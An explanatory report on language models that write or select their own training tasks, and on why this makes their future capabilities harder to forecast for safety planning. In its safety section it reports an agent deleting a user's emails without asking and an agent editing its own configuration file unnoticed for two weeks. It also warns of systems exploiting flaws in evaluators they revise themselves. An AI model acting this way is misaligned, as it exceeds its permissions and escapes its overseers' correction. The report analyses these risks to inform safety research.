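# Why self-chosen curricula make a model's future capabilities harder to anticipate and evaluate

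## How a model can choose its own training tasks

A self-chosen curriculum is a set of training tasks that an AI system selects or writes during its own training, within limits set by its developers. The word "curriculum" covers both the tasks and their order. Most such systems are large language models, which produce text and computer code, and most of them learn by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) makes high-scoring attempts more likely. People usually choose the tasks, but since about 2025 a growing number of research groups have left part of that choice to the model, mainly in programming, mathematics and the use of software tools.

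Researchers let models choose their own training tasks mostly for practical reasons, since good tasks are expensive to write. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds the more distant worry that a system more intelligent than people might learn little from the tasks people give it. But people who assemble a training set have some idea of what a model will learn from it. When the model assembles the set, developers may no longer be able to predict which skills will appear and when. Much safety planning relies on these predictions. For example, developers' safety frameworks define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place, and those safeguards take time to build.

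### How developers ordinarily anticipate a model's skills

In this report, a capability is a kind of task that a model can complete at a stated rate under stated conditions. An example is repairing reported bugs in unfamiliar software nine times in ten, given an hour of computing time. A capability forecast is a prediction, made before or during training, of which capabilities a model will have and when.

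The simplest way to forecast what a model will be able to do is to look at its training data. Levine (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, observes that people still largely curate this data for the model. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it processed every source of text for its model MAI-Thinking-1 in-house, used no text generated by language models in pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), and afterwards put extra weight on science, mathematics and coding. For reinforcement learning, developers buy or build individual tasks. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them, several of whom put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A company that buys several thousand spreadsheet tasks can reasonably expect its next model to be better at spreadsheets.

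Developers cannot tell from the training data alone how much a model will improve, so they train a series of small models, measure the error of each, and fit a curve that relates error to computing power, model size or the amount of data. They then extend this curve, called a scaling law, to models far larger than any they have trained. Curves of this general kind can fit very closely. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, fits S-shaped curves to five models' average scores on 134 tasks, with R² values between 0.997 and 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But those curves relate scores to the hours a finished model spends working in the test environments, so they do not forecast the outcome of a training run.

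Developers also extrapolate from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, tracks the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, a successor could complete tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours a year after that. Anthropic estimates that this length has recently doubled roughly every four months, and infers that models could complete tasks of several days during 2026 and several weeks in 2027.

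Developers can then correct their forecasts during training by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. They again rely on knowing what the model has practised to choose the tests, so they will test it on spreadsheets if it has practised using them.

### Three degrees of self-choice

Research papers describe self-chosen curricula using three roles. A proposer (also called a conjecturer, challenger or generator) produces training tasks, a solver attempts them and learns from the results, and a verifier checks whether each answer is correct. The verifier may be an ordinary program or another model. The proposer and solver are often the same model given different instructions. How much the model chooses varies considerably between systems, and this section distinguishes three degrees.

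In the mildest form, the system only picks tasks from a fixed pool. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes one such method, Prioritized Level Replay, for agents that learn in video games and mazes. At each step it either draws an unseen level or replays an old one, favouring those from which the agent seems to have most left to learn. Something similar happens in commercial training. One person Barber and Denain spoke to suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, since some of the impossible ones become learnable later, and discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. In both cases, people write the selection rule, and the model's past results determine which tasks it selects. Because the pool is fixed, a developer can still list every task the model could encounter.

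When the proposer writes tasks in a format that humans set, the developers know the form of every task and how the check works, but not the content. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes a word problem together with its mathematical formulation and a program that implements it. The solver sees only the word problem and has to reconstruct the rest. The format can be very broad. In Levine's experiment, a generator writes programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and a second model learns to predict the bytes that those programs print. Both models start from random weights, so the self-chosen curriculum extends to pre-training.

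In some systems, the proposer writes the test as well as the task. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a proposer explores a simulated environment, such as a household or a collection of apps, declares a goal, carries it out, and writes an instruction for the solver. The solver passes if it leaves the environment in a state that matches a snapshot taken when the proposer finished. Snapshots along the way serve as tests of partial progress. The developers still supply the rule for deciding whether two states match. Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier system, *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, in which a prompted model writes even the program that checks the result, along with a sample solution and some failing cases.

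The degrees of self-choice are not sharply separated in practice. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) use ordinary reasoning questions but have no answer key, so they treat the solver's most common answer as correct. They note that this measures agreement, not correctness. The standard of success therefore comes from the model being trained, even though the task format is conventional. In the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use a coarser scale of five levels, from a human judgement on every training example (L0) to a loop in which tasks, rewards and model all adapt together (L4). All three degrees of self-choice belong roughly at L3, where the system generates or selects tasks during learning while people control the broad goals, constraints and starting conditions. Yang and colleagues regard L4 as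 an idealisation.

### The Absolute Zero Reasoner, step by step

The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues built on existing language models of 3 to 14 billion weights, is the best-known system in which a model writes tasks in a human format. Each task is based on a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. For example, if the program reverses a list and the input is 1, 2, 3, the output is 3, 2, 1. Hiding one of the three parts makes a puzzle. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that yields a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

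A round of training begins when the proposer receives six earlier triplets, drawn at random from a growing store, and an instruction to write something different from them. It returns a program and an input, without the output. Python then runs the program. The system rejects the proposal if the run fails, if two runs give different results, or if the program uses a forbidden module, such as one for random numbers or operating system access. Otherwise the result becomes the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key, and the completed triplet goes into the store whether or not the proposer is rewarded for it. For puzzles that ask for a program, the proposer instead takes a program from the store and adds new inputs and a short description. The solver sees half of the resulting examples and has to write a program that also gets the other half right.

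The same model then attempts the puzzles as the solver, and Python checks its answers. When the solver has to find an input, any input that produces the required output counts as correct. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong or badly formatted one gets a penalty.

At the end of the round, a single update changes the model that plays both roles. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of puzzle, and makes outputs that scored above average more likely. The next round starts with this slightly different model. Zhao and colleagues ran 500 such rounds. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

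What steers all this is the proposer's pay, a learnability reward: a score that pays the proposer for tasks the solver can sometimes but not always solve. To estimate it, the system lets the solver attempt a proposed task eight times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward *r* is

*r* = 1 − *s* when 0 < *s* < 1, and *r* = 0 when *s* = 0 or *s* = 1.

Suppose the proposer writes a puzzle about sums of neighbouring numbers and the solver gets it right once in eight attempts. Then *s* is 0.125 and the proposer's reward is 0.875. The solver trains on this puzzle and others like it, and some rounds later it succeeds six times in eight. The reward for the same puzzle is now 0.25, and it would fall to zero if the solver succeeded all eight times. If the average reward for puzzles of that type is 0.5 throughout, the early reward was above average, so the update made the proposer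 more likely to write such puzzles. The later reward is below average, so the update makes the proposer less likely to write them, and it moves on to something else.

Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. This is consistent with a formula that gives the highest reward for a single success in eight attempts, because the number of successes depends partly on luck. If the solver has a one-in-twenty chance of solving a puzzle, it will fail all eight attempts about two times in three, and the proposer then gets no reward. The average reward for a puzzle with a true success rate of *p* is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, so the proposer does best by writing puzzles that the solver gets right about 26% of the time.

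Other groups place the peak elsewhere. Liu and colleagues use 1 − |2*s* − 1|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and they add small bonuses for tasks with several stages and for varied exploration. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) has the same half-way peak as its starting point. The choice of formula makes more difference than one might expect:

| Successes in eight attempts | Pay under 1 − *s*, with zero at both ends | Pay under 1 − \|2*s* − 1\| |
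|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second formula, the proposer's reward for the puzzle increased as the solver's success count rose from one to six. Given the same solver progress, the first formula would steer a proposer away from the topic, while the second would still steer one toward it.

A success rate is also a rather crude guide to what a task teaches. A proposer can lower it by writing tasks that are badly posed or have no solution, so *Skill Self-Play* adds a filter that withholds the reward unless a task is structurally sound. *CompassPlay* (2026) measures whether training on a candidate task would push the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. In its coding experiments, people supply the reference problems and their solutions, which gives developers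 back some influence over the curriculum's direction even though they write none of its tasks.

Whatever the reward formula, the next tasks depend on what the solver has just learned, because the reward changes as the solver improves and every new proposal takes its examples from the store of past triplets. Wei and colleagues make this dependence explicit by having a separate model compare the solver's failed attempts with successful ones, record the cause of each failure, and set the subjects of later questions in proportion to how often each cause appears. If the record held thirty failures to check a formula's domain and ten failures to check when an inequality becomes an equality, three quarters of the targeted questions in the next round would concern domains. The system also generates some exploratory questions without using the record, and their share shrinks as failures accumulate.

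A proposer produces its tasks during training, so developers can read the full sequence, called the task stream, during or after the run, but they cannot inspect it beforehand as they could a purchased set of tasks. This is one reason researchers link such methods with open-ended systems, whose outputs become harder to predict for an observer who stops watching.

Training the proposer made a modest contribution in this system. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and merely prompted the model for tasks, the average score over coding and mathematics tests fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the six past examples had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8. Even without proposer training, the curriculum was self-chosen, because the tasks still came from the model as it was being trained. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) uses no reward for the proposer at all. The model writes problems,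 a program interpreter supplies the answers, and a filter favours problems on which the model's own attempts disagree. The accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights on a fresh exam roughly doubled. A model can therefore shape its own curriculum without being rewarded for doing so. Rewarding the proposer adds a systematic pull towards tasks that the solver sometimes completes but often fails.

### Where the methods come from

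The idea is much older than language models. From the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on what he called artificial curiosity, in which a program earns reward for finding things it can still learn to predict. Zhao and colleagues trace their own design to his work of the early 2000s, in which one agent invents questions for another to answer. In 2017 Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced asymmetric self-play. One copy of an agent, Alice, does something in a simple environment, and a second copy, Bob, has to repeat or undo it. Alice's reward grows with the extra time Bob needs. POET, a system that Rui Wang and colleagues published in 2019, evolved obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that had to cross them, and discarded courses that were too easy or too hard for the current walkers. A year later Michael Dennis and colleagues named the general problem unsupervised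 environment design, which Jiang describes as the automatic generation of an endless series of training environments at the edge of the learner's abilities. Badly posed tasks caused some of the same trouble in this earlier work. In a racing game that Jiang studied, a track generator was rewarded for the difference between two learners' results, and it often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit one of them. The older systems mostly varied the settings of one simulator, such as the position of walls or the roughness of the ground, whereas a language model can write a task about anything that fits into words or code, which makes the range of possible tasks far larger.

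### Use in leading laboratories

As of late 2026, the documented uses are research projects on fairly small models, along with some open-source releases. Companies have taken part in some of this work. Members of the LongCat team at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, worked on the failure-recording system of Wei and colleagues, which used solvers with 4 and 8 billion weights. Qualcomm's research arm took part in the snapshot method of Liu and colleagues, whose largest agent had 30 billion weights. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) comes closest to a production tool. The company released an environment in which one agent writes new tasks in a two-player game with another, so the tasks can become harder and more varied.

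The available evidence, though patchy, suggests that people are the main source of training tasks at the laboratories with the strongest models. Barber and Denain describe a fast-growing trade in which specialist start-ups, older data suppliers and the laboratories' own staff build tasks and the environments to run them in. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments within a year. Spending on that scale would make little sense if models already wrote all the tasks the laboratories needed. But one researcher told them it is hard to make sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs" (large language models) to do the work, so some unknown share of the tasks sold as human work may come from models. Those tasks would count as a self-chosen curriculum only if the model in training wrote them or its results determined which ones came next.

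The laboratories have disclosed more about a related subject, the automation of AI research. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic stated in September that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. In Anthropic's most ambitious example, Claude agents designed every experiment in a research project, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The 26% figure doesn't show whether Claude writes training tasks for its successor or does other work, such as making existing code run faster.

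Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. They also find no systematic reporting by the leading laboratories on how much of their development work AI does, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and senior researchers at Microsoft and Meta signed a paper, in a personal capacity, calling for urgent transparency about how far companies have automated model development, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026).

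Public information does not establish whether any leading laboratory trains its best models on tasks the models wrote for themselves, or at what scale. The laboratories' silence is weak evidence either way, because they have a commercial reason not to disclose this. Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential as one motive for building tasks in-house, and a curriculum chosen by a model would reveal at least as much about those priorities as one written by people.

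## The case that developers lose foresight

The worry that a system will exceed its designers' forecasts if it sets its own challenges is older than the language models described so far. It comes from research on open-ended search, in which programmers set up the conditions for a creative process and then see what it produces. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) contrast this with directed search, the usual practice in machine learning, where training pushes a model towards a formal objective that expresses the desired result.

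### From incentives to products

In directed search, the incentive closely matches the goal. For example, someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about what pressure will eventually lead to something valuable. Evolution favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, and nobody could have predicted human intelligence from that rule. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of such a system to the regulator of an economy. They argue that the starting conditions are often so far removed from the eventual products that predicting the effect of even a small change may be intractable, because early accidents shape what comes later and the parts of the system keep adapting to one another.

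The learnability reward in the Absolute Zero Reasoner takes no account of what a puzzle is about. A developer who reads the formula can expect the puzzles to get harder as the solver improves, and *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that they did. But the formula doesn't show whether the puzzles will concern sorting, text processing or number theory.

Ecoffet and colleagues allow that open-ended searches may instead be predictable, with many different runs converging towards higher-level regularities, or attractors. The evidence from nature is mixed. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution ran again, human-level intelligence would probably not reappear, but unrelated species have often evolved similar adaptations. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the people who released cane toads in Australia damaged the ecology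 without affecting the problem they meant to solve.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a direct test of whether a search's starting conditions predict the skills it produces. Researchers would run a search for a fixed period, split it into several copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. If the copies ended up with the same skills, the starting conditions would be a usable guide. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, and their argument gives a reason to doubt forecasts without showing that forecasting must fail.

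### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea precisely. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, research papers or checkpoints of a model in training. At time *t*, an observer uses everything seen so far to predict the artifact at a later time *T*. The prediction's error is ℓ(*t*, *T*), and E stands for its average over chance variation in the artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions (∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is").

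Novelty: ∀*t*, ∀*T* > *t*, ∃*T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Learnability: ∀*T*, ∀*t* < *T*, ∀*t*′ with *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Novelty means that whenever an observer stops watching, some later artifact will always be even harder to predict. Learnability means that watching for longer lets the observer better predict any given future artifact.

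Hughes and colleagues use a television to explain why their definition requires both novelty and learnability. If the screen shows only random static, the observer soon models the static as well as possible, and novelty ends. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) gives an earlier definition, which requires only that a process keep generating things that are new to the observer. Hughes and colleagues see it as an advantage of their definition that it can exclude white noise.

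It is easy to read more comfort into learnability than the condition contains. Suppose an observer tries to predict the skills of successive checkpoints, with these invented errors:

| Forecast made at | Error for checkpoint 2 | Error for checkpoint 3 | Error for checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Checkpoint 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Checkpoint 3 | – | – | 5 |

The errors rise along each row, as novelty requires, and fall down each column, as learnability requires. Yet the error for the next checkpoint grows from 3 to 4 to 5, even though the observer keeps watching. The definition allows next-step forecasts to worsen, as they do here, or to improve. More observation always improves the forecast for a given checkpoint under this definition, but it may not improve it enough. A developer who needs two checkpoints' notice to prepare a safeguard faces the larger errors of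 5 and 6.

### The inference to safety

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to safety. Since novelty guarantees that some later artifact will be harder to foresee, they call unpredictability "structurally part" of open-endedness. On this view, better forecasting methods can't remove the problem, because a system that stopped surprising its observers would no longer be open-ended. They contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward at least gives people reason to expect high-scoring behaviour. A self-chosen curriculum falls somewhere between the two, because the reward formula stays fixed but the tasks that earn the reward change with the solver.

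They then treat safety as something that can lapse. In notation matching the definition above, let

*R*(*t*, *T*) = E[harm from artifact *T* | the observer's model at time *t*].

An artifact counts as acceptably safe if this expected harm is no greater than a threshold ε. Safety certification fails over time if

∃ *t* < *t*′ < *t*″ such that *R*(*t*, *t*′) ≤ ε and *R*(*t*, *t*″) > ε.

Suppose a developer tests a coding model in the fourth week of training and concludes that the fifth week's checkpoint will be safe. The developer may well be right, but the finding doesn't cover the model in week twelve. By then, the proposer has moved on to puzzles about memory errors, and the model can use such errors to break into servers.

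However, the formula does not fully capture the worry. Both of its estimates are made at time *t*, so a developer for whom it holds can already tell in week four that week twelve will exceed the limit, which is inconvenient but manageable. It is more troubling if the early estimate is wrong. Expressing that case requires a second estimate, made once the later artifact has appeared: *R*(*t*, *t*″) ≤ ε, but *R*(*t*″, *t*″) > ε.

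Neither kind of failure follows from novelty and learnability alone. A system could write ever more surprising poems without writing a dangerous one. Sheth and colleagues concede that a parallel formula for alignment needs a separate notion of human values, and the measure of harm plays the same role here. The definition does establish that a developer can't assume later artifacts will resemble the ones already tested. How likely a safety finding is to lapse depends on which dangerous skills the system could acquire, which the definition doesn't specify.

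Their recent examples don't settle the matter either. In one, an agent running on the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails after a memory-saving step discarded an instruction to ask first. In another, an agent added instructions to its own configuration file, and people didn't notice the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Both incidents show that approved behaviour may not last, but neither involved a new skill acquired through training. Sheth and colleagues, who recommend continuous evaluation among other safeguards, acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely used.

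The case that developers lose foresight looks stronger for systems that also write their own tests. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) warns that a system able to revise its own evaluators may drift from its original objectives or exploit flaws in the new evaluators, and that the mechanism that would make it open-ended would also make it hard to constrain. Absolute Zero, by contrast, uses Python to determine which answers are correct throughout training, so a developer who can't predict the puzzles still knows the standard by which the solver will improve.

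The case that developers lose foresight depends little on undecidability. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) proves that a system showing open-ended evolution in a strong sense must be undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can settle every question about its future. But this result concerns systems that evolve without limit. A training run of 500 rounds ends, and anyone can find out what it produces by carrying it out. That doesn't help a developer who wants the answer beforehand, but the obstacle is the time and computation needed to find out.

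### Which systems meet the definition

The definition of "open-ended" used here includes novelty, so Sheth and colleagues' argument applies only to systems that someone has shown to have it. No finite experiment could show that a system meets the novelty condition as written, because the condition covers every future moment. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for a time horizon, so a system can be open-ended for only a month, for example.

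Researchers have cited AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human Go players largely by playing against itself, as an example of an open-ended system. Its strategies surprised expert players, who could study them and improve, but then they met new strategies that beat them again. Its moves were hard to predict, but anyone could have forecast that it would get better at Go and would not learn to write software. A claim that a system is open-ended therefore needs to specify what the observer is trying to predict.

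DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in a simulated three-dimensional world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that this world allows more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The developers sampled a large pool of them in advance, and the training system kept selecting those at the edge of the agent's abilities. Hughes and colleagues judge that AdA was open-ended to an observer who looks at checkpoints and tries to predict which capabilities the agent will show. It continually gained new skills, and the selection rule gave these an order that a person could follow. After about a month of training, novelty began to level off because the task space was not rich enough and the network was not large enough to sustain it.

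The one-month limit is evidence against endless growth, but a month can cover a whole training run. A developer deciding in the first week what to prepare for the fourth gains little from knowing that the surprises will stop in the fifth. AdA also had the mildest form of self-choice, with a fixed pool of tasks, yet Hughes and colleagues judged its skills novel to a human observer. However, AdA's developers reported scaling laws for the same agent, so skills may well be unpredictable even when the overall trend is regular.

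Hughes and colleagues give another positive example in POET, a system that evolved obstacle courses alongside simulated walkers. Random changes made the courses novel, but each change was small, so a course's ancestors were a good guide to its features. They expect POET to reach its own plateau once the walkers can cross every terrain it can describe.

Hughes and colleagues judge that language models trained on fixed data are not open-ended for any observer who can model that data, because such an observer eventually learns everything the data contains. They accept that these models may still look open-ended to people, whose memories are limited, and no real developer can model trillions of words in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that even developers often have difficulty predicting how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities. Developers therefore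 never had some of the foresight that self-chosen curricula are said to take away. A definition that sorts systems into open-ended and not open-ended can't show whether self-choice makes forecasts worse, or by how much, which is what matters in practice.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would never find AlphaGo's play novel, while an average player would eventually stop learning from it. By the same reasoning, one training run could be open-ended for the researchers conducting it and incomprehensible to an outside regulator. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring open-endedness by how well people, language models or a learning algorithm predict what a system produces. Neither they nor Sheth and colleagues measure this in a language model that writes its own tasks, so the argument's premise is still an assumption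 for these systems.

### An illustration with two skills

A process can be unpredictable at the outset and quite predictable soon afterwards. Suppose a proposer can write geometry puzzles or algebra puzzles. Both kinds are equally likely at first, and each practice session makes the kind practised likelier to come up again, which could happen because the proposer takes its examples from a store of past puzzles. The standard mathematical model of this is the Pólya urn. An urn holds one red ball for geometry and one black ball for algebra. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

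If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second is two in three, and if that is also red, the chance on the third is three in four. The first three draws therefore all have the same colour half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for three flips of a fair coin. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reports that the share of red balls always settles down, but to a random value. With one ball of each colour at the start, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. So before training, the developer can say almost nothing about the final balance between branches. In one run out of five, a single branch will end up with more than 90% of the practice.

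The picture changes once the developer has watched some draws. If the current share of red is *x* after *n* draws, the final share has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the forecast) of

√(*x*(1 − *x*)/(*n* + 3)).

For an urn that happens to be evenly balanced at the time of the forecast, this gives:

| Draws observed | Standard deviation of the final share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
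| 100 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

After 100 draws, the developer can predict the final share to within about five percentage points, but by then the share is also harder to change. If geometry has 70% of the balls after 100 draws, restoring an even balance takes about 40 extra algebra balls. With the same share after 1,000 draws, it takes about 400. Economists call this growing difficulty lock-in. The developer can redirect the run most easily during the early draws, when it knows least about where the run is heading.

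Draws from the urn follow exactly the same statistical pattern as flips of a coin whose bias was chosen at random beforehand. A developer who watches a single run therefore can't tell whether the model was inclined towards geometry all along or got there by luck. Several runs from the same starting point would show the difference, because they would all end near the same share of geometry if the inclination was built in, but would scatter if it came from luck. The splitting test that Ecoffet and colleagues propose can distinguish the two if researchers split the copies early enough. Copies split after the hundredth draw would mostly end near the same share in either case.

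The urn even meets both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions, if one treats the current share as the artifact and measures the observer's error by its square. From any moment, the share is harder to predict the further ahead one looks, and watching longer always improves the prediction. But the urn never contains more than two skills, and the squared error of a prediction made at the start rises towards one twelfth without ever reaching it. Novelty in this sense can therefore continue forever and still amount to very little.

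Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object more generally that an agent can meet the older definition, by continuing to produce novel and learnable behaviour, without acquiring the information it needs to perform better. They propose measuring how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended only if some agent can keep increasing that amount at a steady rate. An agent with 1,024 possible actions never needs more than ten bits of information, which is enough to pick out any one of them, so its environment fails the test however long the agent learns. This standard is stricter and closer to what a capability forecast is about, because a system could surprise its observers indefinitely under the older definition without becoming any more dangerous.

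In one respect the urn makes forecasting look too easy, because it represents only one junction. Learning algebra may lead to several further subjects, each with branches of its own. Pemantle describes a random walk on a branching tree in which every junction behaves like a separate, independent urn, so an observer who has watched the first junction settle has learned nothing about the second. If real curricula resembled this tree, observers would see each specialisation only after it had begun. Forecasting is easier if the same inclinations appear at one junction after another.

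### When the reward pushes practice back

In a Pólya urn model, practising one kind of task always makes more of it likely, whereas a learnability reward gives nothing for tasks the solver has mastered. Suppose the solver gets a typical geometry puzzle right seven times in eight and a typical algebra puzzle right twice in eight. Under the Absolute Zero formula, the proposer receives a reward of 0.125 for the geometry puzzle and 0.75 for the algebra puzzle, so the update favours algebra, the neglected branch. This correction fails if algebra is still too hard for the solver. It also requires the proposer to write an algebra puzzle now and then, because the update can only reinforce tasks the proposer has produced.

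Friedman's urn has a counterweight of this general kind, because each draw adds some balls of the other colour as well as the colour drawn. Each colour's share then always converges to one half, even if every draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. *Friedman vs. Pólya* (Alves and Rosales, 2025) proves that the share still converges to one half if each draw follows Friedman's rule with any fixed probability above zero and Pólya's rule otherwise. A developer could therefore forecast the final balance before the first draw, which isn't possible with a Pólya urn.

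However, the return to balance can be slow. Alves and Rosales simulated an urn that used Friedman's rule 5% of the time, adding one ball of each colour when it did. They ran simulations of up to 20 million draws and describe the convergence as very slow. In an urn like theirs, the number of draws must grow about 1,450-fold for the average imbalance to halve, so an imbalance at the hundredth draw would still be half as large after some 145,000 draws. A training run could easily end while the early accidents still dominate. A learnability reward may work faster, because its push grows as the solver masters the favoured branch, whereas Friedman's rule adds the same number of balls whatever the balance.

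*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) shows both forces in an experiment with a simulated robot arm. The arm could practise reaching for a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube at a point in space, or stacking one cube on another. It chose at random 40% of the time and otherwise favoured whichever skill was changing fastest, whether that skill was improving or declining. In the five runs shown, the arm always learned reaching first and pushing second, but the order of the other two varied. A few lucky successes at stacking, for example, would count as progress, so the arm would practise stacking more and succeed more often, much as in the urn. Once the arm had mastered a skill, it stopped making progress on it and practised others instead. In one run, its ability to place the cube declined after about 80,000 attempts, and because the decline counted as change, the arm went back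 to practising that skill.

A developer could have forecast which four skills the arm would learn and which two would come first, but not whether stacking would come third or fourth. Early luck affected the timing much more than the final set of skills. This is a fairly favourable case for forecasting, because the random choices prevented any skill from dropping out entirely and people had defined all four in advance, which nobody does for a language model that writes its own Python puzzles.

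Some evidence suggests that in language models the self-reinforcing force often prevails unless developers counter it. The review *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that, in subjects without an automatic check, proposers tend to favour tasks that resemble their pre-training data and neglect rare but demanding ones. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* found that the variety of the model's outputs fell during Absolute Zero training despite the learnability reward, and fell more slowly when the researchers stopped training the proposer. The researchers measured variety in the model's choice of words and symbols, which is only an indirect guide to the range of subjects. *OpenSIR* (2025), which describes a self-play system for mathematics, reports that the problems themselves clustered in a few narrow regions until the developers added a reward for diversity,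 which nearly doubled the number of mathematical concepts covered.

Whether such narrowing hurts foresight depends on what determines its direction. If proposers drift towards whatever was most common in pre-training, as the review suggests, then every run from the same starting model should drift the same way, and developers could learn the direction from one small trial. That would be an attractor of the kind Ecoffet and colleagues hoped to find. If the direction depends on chance early in training, as it did for the robot arm's last two skills, one run would be a poor guide to the next. Researchers could distinguish these cases by repeating a small self-play run with ten different random seeds and comparing the subjects of the puzzles.

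## The case that progress stays predictable or reaches a ceiling

A developer may be able to predict how good a solver will become without knowing which tasks the proposer will write. AdA, DeepMind's agent for simulated worlds, followed scaling laws even while its skills were new to observers, and the novelty levelled off after about a month. People who doubt that self-chosen curricula make progress unpredictable can argue from the first fact that progress follows a smooth curve whatever the tasks are, or from the second that self-play soon runs out of useful tasks and so leaves little to predict. Each argument has some experimental support, but the two are hard to combine, because a system that stalls after two rounds hardly follows a smooth curve.

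### A scaling law for self-written programs

The best evidence for a smooth curve comes from Levine's experiment with a universal Turing machine, in which a proposer writes programs and a learner tries to predict their output byte by byte. The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations, and any string of them runs without an error. In each round the system runs new programs, slightly altered copies of earlier successes, and replayed old programs. The learner then takes one training step on the output, and the proposer takes one towards programs with a higher reward.

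Paying the proposer for difficulty alone would fail here, because any program becomes hard to predict if it prints random bytes. Levine's team instead pays for programs whose output would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently moved. Leaving out a factor that rescales each weight, the reward is

*r* = |*g* · *d*|

where *g* is the gradient of the learner's error on the program's output, which measures how strongly that output would change each weight, and *d* is the difference between the learner's weights halfway through the training so far and its weights now. Suppose the learner has only two weights and *d* is (3, 0), so only the first weight has moved. A program with gradient (2, 0) earns 6. A program with gradient (0, 2), which would change only the second weight, earns nothing. One that the learner has already mastered might have gradient (0.1, 0) and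 earn 0.3. Random bytes push the weights in inconsistent directions, so they tend to earn little.

The team then tested the learner on web text, images, speech, melodies, human DNA, formal mathematics and source code. Neither model had trained on any of it. For each kind of data, the team fitted the curve

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

where *L* is the prediction error in bits per byte, *C* is the computing power used, *E* is a floor that the error approaches but never reaches, and *A* and α are constants. The exponent α sets the speed of improvement. With ten times the computing power, the part of the error above the floor shrinks to 10^(−α) of its previous size.

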